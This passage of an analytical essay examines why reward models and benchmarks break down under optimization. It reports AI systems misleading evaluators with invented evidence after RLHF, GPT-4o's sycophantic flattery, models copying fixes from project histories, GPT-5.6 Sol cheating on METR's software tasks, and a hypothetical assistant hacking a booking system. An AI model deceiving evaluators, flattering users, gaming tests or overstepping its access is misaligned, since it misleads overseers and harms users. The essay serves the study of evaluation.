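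Wahi proposes letting simple mechanical checks overrule a language-model judge. Such a check could have rejected the empty rubric for containing no criteria. But it couldn't determine whether a summary's emphasis is right, so Wahi keeps a language model in the process as an adviser.

### When competent judges still disagree

If a judge read every criterion correctly and nobody could name a missing one, disagreement about which answer is better would start to look like the 4–3 vote on the wedding post. None of these studies set out to measure such disagreement, but Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison contains a hint of it. The reference models were unanimous both with and without the rubric on only 255 of the 500 questions, so without the rubric they were split or tied on at most 245.

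That figure could be high for several reasons other than the lack of a right answer. The three models differed even about factual correctness, where there usually is a right answer. All three rated the trained model's answers as less accurate than the original's, but one put the decline at 0.55 points and another at 1.11. At least one was probably miscounting errors, and a model that miscounts errors will sometimes pick the wrong answer overall. The models may also weigh completeness and conciseness differently. If each model's weighting is consistent, adding a record of which model is judging would repair the fit.

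A better test would begin with pairs of answers for which the judges agree on every criterion and factual claim but disagree about which answer is better. Researchers would have each judge compare each pair several times, in both orders, and then show it the other judges' reasons. If the judges then converged, they probably disagreed at first because some had overlooked details. If each stuck to a different verdict, the judges would differ consistently in how they weight the criteria. If the same judge kept changing its verdict, its preference would be weak or its output random.

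Even that test would bear only indirectly on whether "a good summary" has an exact form. A language-model judge is a fixed function of the text it receives, apart from deliberate randomness in how it produces text. Comparing three judges would show whether their functions give the same results, but even complete agreement would not show that any of them matches what people mean. To learn that, researchers have to ask people, who also disagree about quality and sometimes change their minds.

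## Experiments in which people judge the optimized outputs

People who use a word like "good" are the best available authority on what they mean by it. If researchers show them heavily optimized outputs, they may agree that the outputs are bad, which would mean their concept still works where the learned specification has failed. They may also be fooled, find that the word no longer clearly applies, or change their minds about what they want. Researchers have observed all of these reactions, but in separate experiments on different tasks.

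### Summaries that readers easily reject

Stiennon and colleagues produced their increasingly optimized summarizers by weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They published some summaries from a model that had moved about 250 nats. Its summary of a post about a landlord who had not repaired a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ends with a misspelled plea for help. Summaries of posts about gymnastics, a roommate's rent and old scars contain much of the same wording, including "negatively effecting". The researchers describe these summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though they still convey the rough gist of the posts.

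The researchers' agreement figures come from ordinary summaries, but a lopsided preference rate also implies agreement. If labelers prefer the optimized summary in a share q of comparisons, two labelers who independently judge the same pair agree, on average, at least

q² + (1 − q)²

of the time. For q = 0.05, this is 90.5%. For q = 0.5 it is only 50%, because the labelers might be torn about every pair, or might all agree that the optimized summary is better for half the posts and worse for the rest. A developer can distinguish these cases only by giving each pair to several labelers, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison.

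ROUGE, a simpler proxy for people's judgement, scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a human-written one. Its scores agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from a model trained only to imitate, but about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained on human feedback.

So people could still apply their idea of a good summary at the strongest levels of optimization. But all three explanations predict that people will reject garbled text, so summaries from just past the breaking point would have been more informative.

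### Answers that persuade people but are wrong

Some optimized outputs are much harder to reject. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two tasks in which every output is either right or wrong. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already determined the right answers. In the other, a model wrote Python programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test for the problem, about 34 on average.

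The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models in separate runs. One was task-specific and trained to imitate people's evaluations of answers and arguments. The other was general and trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human evaluations of programs to fit a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so training instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts. The correlation between different people's verdicts was 0.63, and the correlation between people's verdicts and true correctness was 0.49.

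Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Each task had 250 questions. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts considerably:

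| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

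The first two columns of figures also suggest that nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. For a rough estimate, suppose the model was right half the time, both before and after training, and evaluators approved a share a of the right answers and b of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then (a + b)/2 and the error rate is (1 − a + b)/2, so the change in a is the change in approval rate minus the change in error rate, and the change in b is the sum of the two changes. With the general reward model, approval of right answers rose by about 2 points and approval of wrong answers by about 17. With the task-specific one, approval of right answers fell by about 10 points and approval of wrong answers rose by about 22.

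The evaluators did not become careless. They used the full three minutes on passages from both the original and the trained model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds) than on the original's (540 seconds). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward.

The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. In one case it supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure made the error easier to find.

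These results support the faulty-source explanation in one important respect. Hurried people systematically approved wrong answers, even though people with enough time had found the right ones. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so an evaluator with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

It is less clear that hurried labels caused the training to go wrong, because the people whose evaluations trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. Wen and colleagues list that model's inputs as the question, the options, and the answer with its argument, and don't mention the passage. If the passage was not an input, the reward model could hardly check the evidence and had to score how convincing the argument sounded. The main fault would then be the missing input, and better labels alone would not have fixed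 it.

As a control, the researchers trained models directly on correctness and had people evaluate 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. So those rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. Both models had only 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the effects may be much larger or smaller in more capable systems.

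A developer who used these evaluators' approval as the reference score would have seen it rise with the proxy score and found no breaking point. When people are the judges, how reassuring the absence of a breakdown is therefore depends on the conditions in which they judged. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind gives an example in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. A user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces somebody else's name with the user's, and the user, seeing only a confirmed reservation, gives a thumbs up. The user would presumably object on learning what had happened, so their idea of a good assistant isn't at fault.

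Wen and colleagues limited the time evaluators had with the optimized outputs. Removing that limit would be a useful next step, because most of the errors should disappear if the faulty-source explanation is right. If careful readers who had the whole passage still disagreed about an answer, the question itself might be unclear.

### Images that no longer match their labels

Optimization can also change an output so much that the original right answer no longer applies. This has happened with *adversarial* images, which an attacker alters slightly to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied such images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as horse, ship and frog. The attack may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its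 range, about 3%. Researchers usually assume that people would hardly notice such changes, so they count any answer other than the original label as an error.

Their best classifier correctly labeled 73.71% of 10,000 attacked test images, about 3 percentage points more than the previous record. They fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and ideal training data. A developer who saw only this plateau might suspect the learning method or conclude that "horse" has no exact form.

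Three of the researchers then classified each of the 2,629 attacked images that the classifier got wrong, marking their confidence as high or low. GPT-4 classified the images too. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four got its original label right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, so about 28% of the classifier's apparent errors might not be errors. Without the invalid images, the classifier's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

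In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier, often because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else. The reference label no longer fits these images, but a new label would fix that, and the concept "horse" remains clear. The other 61%, about 440 images, were ambiguous and showed no clear object. These are better candidates for cases without a right answer, but they make up only about 17% of the classifier's errors. Even for these, a function could return "no clear object" if its developers allowed that answer.

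On average, the raters identified only about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images. Assuming they would have recognised every image that the classifier got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The match is suggestive, but it depends on that assumption and on an extrapolation well beyond the training runs. The three raters, who came from the research team, are also a very small and unrepresentative sample. The images are hard to recognise even before an attack, and the raters had no option to say that an image showed nothing clear.

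Gaziv and colleagues had earlier found, according to Bartoldson and colleagues, that people are more easily fooled by images from attacks on a classifier that developers have already made robust. Presumably an attacker can exploit a weak classifier's mistakes without changing anything that matters to people, but has to change what the picture shows to fool a strong one. If the same is true of summaries, failures at the limits of "good" would become common only after developers had removed the easier ways to exploit a reward model. We could then learn very little from breakdowns of early reward models about whether the concept has such limits.

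### Disagreements that survive discussion

Raters may disagree about an image or a summary because one of them has overlooked something. Researchers can check whether this is the cause by asking the raters to discuss their disagreement. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had online workers discuss disagreements about two kinds of short text. In one task, the workers decided whether a text was sarcastic. In the other, which had objective answers, they decided whether a text expressed a particular relation, such as one between a person and a place.

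Workers first classified ten texts alone and highlighted their evidence. The researchers then formed groups of three for texts on which one member disagreed with the other two. The members argued in a text chat, under pseudonyms, over two sessions. Afterwards, each member chose one of the original labels or a third option, "irresolvable", without seeing the others' new answers until everyone had finished. This avoids two problems with ordinary discussions, where people may have to reach a joint verdict and may give in just to end the discussion.

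The workers also chose from six possible reasons for each disagreement. These fit the explanations of a breakdown quite well:

| Reason offered to workers | What a developer could do if it is the only reason |
|---|---|
| Others could easily miss an important detail | Have labelers read more carefully |
| The text requires expertise | Ask better-informed labelers |
| The text lacks context | Add the context as an input |
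| The answer depends on personal taste | Record who is judging |
| People define the term differently | Record each person's definition, or agree on one |
| The text contains evidence on both sides | Find a weighting, if people have one |

The first two rows describe a faulty source, and the next two describe a function that needs more inputs. Only the last two give much support to the explanation that there is no fixed function, and only if no one finds a stable definition or weighting.

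Schaekermann and colleagues found that whether workers could resolve a disagreement depended on its causes, how divided they were at first, and how much and how well they discussed it. Discussion could also make their answers more accurate. Because the amount of discussion mattered, some disagreements judged "irresolvable" might have been resolved with more time. But a worker outnumbered two to one may give up a correct view, and the disagreement would then only appear to be resolved.

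The worked example uses an invented figure of 0.1 for the probability that informed raters stay split when a right answer exists. The task with objective answers could help replace it, because researchers can count how often people remain divided about texts whose right answer is known. They would need to repeat the task with optimized summaries, since these workers judged ordinary texts, and a summary optimized to be persuasive might keep people divided for longer.

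Chen and Zhang (2023) treat ambiguity and disagreement as separate sources of uncertainty, and their annotation tool scores each item on both. People discuss the items with more disagreement and write new guidelines, while the more ambiguous items get additional context. For the wedding post, the added context might be that the summary is for a friend who wants to give advice. If the seven labelers then agreed, the original vote would have been split because they lacked that context. If they still disagreed, the natural next step would be to discuss how to weigh accuracy against coverage.

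People often seem to disagree about chatbots' answers because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), researchers read 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two datasets and sorted them by cause. Three of them then classified another 50 from each to check whether they applied the categories consistently. The causes included the length and format of an answer, personal taste, and users' different backgrounds and goals. People also disagreed about when an assistant should refuse a request and which of two refusals was better.

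Length is especially relevant to overoptimization. Labelers as a group tend to favour longer answers, but the researchers found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. A reward model fitted to everyone's votes may learn a single preference for length, and a strong optimizer will then produce long answers for people who want short ones. Many of those people would call the result a failure, although each might have a stable preference. Who is asking is the hidden context that makes the pooled score misleading, and recording it could fix the problem. However, the researchers inferred the causes of the disagreement from the examples, so they could not distinguish a lasting preference for short answers from temporary impatience.

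### Ratings with more than one right answer

A question can have more than one acceptable answer even when there is no stable difference between people. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous", but the standard model they present assigns a single hidden reward to each response. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues (2025) examine what goes wrong when researchers check a language-model judge against human ratings as if each item had one correct rating. They find that this problem, which they call *rating indeterminacy*, affects which judge a developer selects and what the developer concludes about the system the judge evaluates. The outcome depends on how raters are allowed to answer, how researchers combine the ratings, and how they measure agreement between people and the judge.

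The worse judge can agree with labelers more often, as an invented example shows. Suppose labelers must say whether each of 100 summaries is acceptable. Sixty have a clear answer. For the other 40, either answer is reasonable, but labelers who have to choose happen to say yes. Judge P is right on 50 of the clear cases and says yes to all 40 open ones, so it agrees with the labelers on 90 summaries. Judge Q is right on 58 of the clear cases but says yes to only half of the open ones, so it agrees on 78.

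| Judge | Agreement if labelers must choose one answer | Agreement if labelers may accept both |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 90% |
| Q | 78% | 98% |

A developer who makes labelers choose one answer will pick P, which makes five times as many real mistakes. If the developer then optimizes summaries against P, the breakdown may come sooner than with Q. The failure would result partly from requiring one answer where people accept two, though it would look like a defect in the judge.

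A developer can avoid this by letting raters accept several answers, but the resulting function then returns a set of acceptable verdicts, and an optimizer can choose freely within that set. This does little harm if people really find the alternatives equally acceptable, but more if they accept them only because they haven't read closely, since an optimizer may find the differences they missed.

### Criteria that change during grading

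People sometimes revise their idea of a good output after they start judging. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The user describes criteria, or lets the tool suggest some, and grades a sample of outputs as good or bad. The tool then selects the checks that best match the grades. Nine professionals who worked with language models tried EvalGen on a task adapted from a real application.

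The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Even participants who graded outputs before writing any criteria refined their criteria as they graded more, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Some criteria also seemed to depend on the particular outputs a participant had seen. The researchers conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged outputs.

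One interpretation is that the participants discovered what they had meant all along, and changed their old grades because they now saw them as mistakes. Nobody writing instructions for the Reddit summaries would have thought to forbid ending every summary with the same misspelled plea for help, but anyone asked about it would surely have objected. So a criterion can depend on a particular output in that nobody thinks of it until the output appears, even if people would have given the same verdict beforehand. Similarly, Demski points out that people can recognise correct English without being able to state its rules.

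The other interpretation is that the participants made up part of the meaning as they went along. Someone who had never considered whether a summary may use dense abbreviations might have had no view, and then adopted a rule because the first example looked clever or ugly. If Waismann is right about open texture, we should expect cases like this. The changed grades don't rule this out, since EvalGen uses all the grades together to select its checks, and a participant with a new rule would therefore have a practical reason to apply it to earlier outputs.

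Shankar and colleagues studied nine people, mainly to test the tool, so their results can't establish which interpretation is right. The study does undermine the idea that developers can write a complete rubric in advance and then leave it alone. But that idea concerns what people can list, whereas whether a fixed function exists depends on the verdicts they would reach after seeing enough outputs.

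Whether people are discovering their criteria or making them up matters most under repeated optimization. If they are discovering them, labelling each new batch of outputs should bring the reward model closer to a fixed target, as it did in the experiments with a gold model. If they are making them up, each batch may also change the target, so a system could influence the standard by which people judge it just by showing them some outputs before others.

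### How to tell discovery from invention

A suitable experiment would vary the order in which people see the outputs. Researchers could fit two reward models with different faults and optimize a summarizer heavily against each, producing two sets of fluent but odd summaries. One set might be extremely compressed, and the other might hedge every claim. Half the participants would grade the first set and half the second, revising their criteria as they went. Both groups would then judge the same new test summaries, swap sets, and judge another batch of test summaries.

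If people discover their criteria, the groups may well differ after the first stage, because each has noticed different faults, but they should agree after the swap, when both have seen the same outputs. If people invent their criteria, the group that saw compressed summaries first may keep the rule it adopted then, so the groups would still differ.

Agreement rates give a simple measure of the difference. If a share p of one group and a share q of the other accept a test summary, then agreement between two people in the same group exceeds agreement between people in different groups by, on average,

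(p − q)².

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, people agree 60% of the time within groups and 44% of the time between them. For a single test summary, about 20 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.8 and 0.4 at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 0.6 and 0.5 would take nearly 400 people per group, though using many test summaries would reduce that number.

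A lasting difference could also come from stubbornness, since people often stick to a first impression even when there is a right answer. To test for this, the researchers would need to run the same procedure on a task with known answers, such as checking factual claims. If the order had just as strong a lasting effect there, its effect on the summaries would not be evidence of invention. If the groups came to agree on the factual claims but still disagreed on the summaries, the result would be hard to explain unless some of the criteria had no settled content beforehand.

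The participants should judge some of the same summaries again a month later. If the order has no effect but many people reverse their verdicts, their preferences were probably weak, or the summaries were about equally good. The researchers would have to exclude cases in which the facts had changed. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, people compare answers about who is president of South Africa, and the correct answer will change even if people's standards for judging answers stay the same.

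Even if both groups reached the same verdicts, those verdicts might not have been part of the meaning from the start, because people with similar purposes might all invent the same rule. The distinction would make little practical difference to a developer. If people reach the same verdicts whatever order they see the outputs in, and keep to them afterwards, a fixed function can represent those verdicts, and more labels from people who have seen the strange cases should help to find that function.

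## Observations of deployed systems and of benchmarks

In an experiment, researchers can fix the target or vary the order in which people see outputs. Companies that run AI systems for the public rarely do either, but millions of people may see the results. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, have described cases in which a score did not measure what it was meant to. These involve a chatbot that flattered its users, coding tests that rejected correct programs, and a measurement that changed greatly depending on how METR scored cheating.

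### A chatbot update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was far too eager to please. They changed its system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

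OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the responses. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

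Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose flattery originally lowers a response's total reward by 1.2 points, and each of three changes makes it 0.5 points more rewarding. Flattery still lowers the reward by 0.7 points after any one change and by 0.2 after any two. After all three, it raises the reward by 0.3, and training starts to favour it. A developer who tests the changes one at a time would see no problem.

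OpenAI changed the score itself and may not have optimized any harder than before. It gives no figures for how far training moved the model or for the proxy and reference scores during training, so outsiders cannot tell whether there was a breaking point that a shorter run would have avoided.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good before the release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, and these users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

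The trial was a poor reference score for flattery, because such trials also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, both the training signal and the trial will overrate it, just as two language-model judges can share an error.

People recognised the fault quickly. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called it "a big story" within days. A user on OpenAI's forum complained of "absurd, unearned praise" in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*. But the quick reaction is weaker evidence of widespread dissatisfaction than it seems, because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. Complaints from one in a thousand would have meant half a million people, enough for a scandal even if everyone else was content.

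OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. This is better evidence that the concept was intact. It also largely answers Großmann's worry about hindsight, since the company didn't need the bad outcome to decide that flattery was unwanted. The meaning of "a good response" was therefore clear enough to rule out gross flattery, and the score was wrong.

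As with the garbled summaries, milder cases would be better evidence of which explanation is right. Suppose somebody shows the chatbot a weak first poem. Some people want encouragement and others want criticism. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its initial account of the episode, concedes that "a single default can't capture every preference". The company planned to let users choose between several default personalities, which amounts to adding an input. If people have stable preferences about encouragement, this should resolve much of the disagreement.

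The purpose of a conversation may be another missing input. OpenAI noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Excessive praise for a birthday poem does little harm, but being just as enthusiastic about someone's plan to leave a job might harm them. People seem to have changed what they ask about, but not necessarily what they mean by good advice, since a friend who agreed with everything was already a poor adviser before chatbots existed.

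The trial users who liked the update don't clearly count against this diagnosis. They were rating several changes at once, and some may have liked the other improvements enough to tolerate the flattery. Others may have enjoyed the compliments without noticing that bad work earned the same praise. OpenAI says it relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. If those users would object after seeing the whole pattern, their ratings were a faulty source, like the hurried judgments of people misled by persuasive wrong answers.

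OpenAI doesn't report asking the trial users again, and some might have preferred the flattering model even then. That would be evidence against a single function of message and response that suits everybody, but not against one that also takes the user as an input. OpenAI could test this by showing trial users a week of conversations, including identical praise for good and bad work, and asking for their verdicts immediately and a month later.

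OpenAI's planned remedies mostly fit the faulty-source explanation. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously, and block releases over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. Its immediate fix was to restore the old model, which doesn't show that better-sourced ratings would have prevented the failure. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Measuring how much the thumbs signal contributed would require training the same update with and without that signal, and OpenAI reports no such comparison.

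### Coding tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, measures whether a model can fix faults in real software. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source projects. The model sees the project's code and a description of the fault, but not the tests that will check its answer. Some of these tests fail until the fault is fixed, and others check that everything else still works. A problem counts as solved only if the model's answer passes all of them, so passing the tests stands in for fixing the fault.

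OpenAI knew that some of the tests were unfair. In 2024, three experienced engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems for OpenAI, which kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems caused the remaining failures. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they found.

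OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. In one case, the original change fixed three issues, but the description covered only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

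The 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that models had reached. OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably much lower than 59.4%.

Such faults matter more as models improve. Suppose 10 of 100 problems are impossible to pass honestly. A model that solves half of the other 90 fails 55 problems, of which 18% are faulty. A model that solves 95% of the other 90 fails about 14.5 problems on average, of which 69% are faulty. Tests that are adequate for comparing weak models can therefore be nearly useless for comparing strong ones.

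Models can also pass an unfair test if they have already seen the answer. The audit found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, presumably because these were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Those problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months.

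These are mostly cases of a faulty source. The projects' maintainers wrote the tests to check one specific change, and engineers who looked carefully could identify the tests' flaws. Someone could fix the mismatch by naming the required function in the description or by rewriting the tests to check only the program's behavior. OpenAI notes that some descriptions allow several valid interpretations while the tests accept only one. A better test could accept all the valid interpretations, so nothing suggests that "fixes the fault" lacks a usable definition.

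Better tests are hard to get, though. OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 it published an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

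Some of these faults made tasks too easy. The agents found that 4.1% of all tasks had tests that checked too little to catch an incomplete fix, while the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. They may have disagreed about how thorough a test has to be, which has no obvious exact answer. But any particular test can be made more thorough without deciding exactly when a test counts as broken.

The figures also imply that models passed some tasks they should have failed. Even a model that passed every sound task and every task with weak tests would score only 75% to 77%, depending on whose labels we use. A model that scored 80.3% must also have passed at least 26 to 37 tasks that reviewers considered broken for other reasons. It might have inferred the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or it might have memorized the answer.

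The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes an experiment by Cursor, a coding tool company, which found that the model Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor sealed the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

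Of these cases, this comes closest to a controlled comparison, but the account is second-hand and Cursor changed two conditions at once. If the model had been unable to solve any of the problems it looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32%. The actual fall suggests that it could have solved roughly three quarters of them without looking. Its high score therefore exaggerated its ability, but by much less than you might infer from the 63% figure.

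The right verdict on a program that copies the project's own solution depends on why the person is asking. The copy may be enough for someone who just wants the fault fixed, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model can write a fix itself.

### Whether a model that cheats has completed the task

METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long people would need, that the model completes half the time. It isn't how long the model can keep working, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

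METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
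|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. To see why the treatment of cheating matters, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 30 hours. It honestly completes three, honestly fails three, and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The corresponding time horizons are below 30 hours, about 30 hours, and above 30 hours.

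The estimate depends heavily on a few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is much of the reason the confidence interval is so wide.

Counting cheating as success instead of failure multiplies the time horizon estimate by at least 24. By comparison, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a large systematic error in the human completion times would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Time horizons have recently doubled roughly every four months, and at that pace a factor of 24 equals about a year and a half of progress.

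For most of these attempts, the intended meaning of "completed the task" seems plain. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, and R&D World reports that OpenAI's documentation for the model also calls the behaviour cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that earlier models, when asked, disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users didn't want them. A model might only be repeating what people usually say about cheating, but even that would suggest that the intended meaning is easy enough to learn and that the difficulty is getting the model to act on it.

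Each estimate could still be useful for some purpose. A customer who wants to know how often the model does the work honestly should count cheating as failure. This may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve tasks it cheated on. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids this problem only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks without cheating as it did on the rest. Counting them as successes measures how often the model gets past the scoring program, which few people would consider the same as completing the task.

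If METR fixed the bugs and reran those tasks, each cheating attempt would presumably become an honest success or failure. The model's honest time horizon therefore probably lies between the extremes in the table. The main obstacle to a narrower estimate is a lack of data about what the model can do, rather than the meaning of "completed". Judging by the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared, METR thought the model's abilities were not far beyond its competitors'.

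Whether an attempt counts as cheating may be ambiguous in borderline cases. METR thinks the amount of cheating can depend on the exact wording of the instructions. If a task doesn't mention whether the model may look up a published solution, two careful people could reasonably classify the same attempt differently. METR doesn't report how often its reviewers disagreed about what counted as cheating. It could measure this by having several people classify each attempt independently, then make the instructions explicit and see whether the disagreements disappear.

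### Which failures become public

Most of the faults in these benchmarks have a clear remedy, which is unsurprising given how the tasks are chosen. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring favours clearly defined tasks over the messiness of real work. A benchmark designer who needs a program to judge success will leave out tasks for which nobody can write one. The coding audits therefore provide little evidence about words like "helpful", which might be much harder to define.

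METR has started to include less clear-cut tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say the capabilities that matter for AI research are increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these could show whether informed people agree about good work as well as bad, but only if METR has several people judge the same outputs and publishes how often they disagree.

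The organisations involved also control much of what outsiders learn. OpenAI wrote both accounts of the flattery episode, and Willison found the first "relatively thin". METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

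Even if companies were completely honest, the published cases would not be a fair sample, because a company is much more likely to withdraw a system and explain itself when nearly everyone agrees that something went wrong. Suppose clear faults and contested ones are equally common, and companies publish accounts of 40% of the clear faults but only 5% of the contested ones. Then 89% of published accounts would describe clear faults. To learn how common contested cases are, a company would have to pick conversations at random, including ones nobody complained about, and have several informed people judge each.
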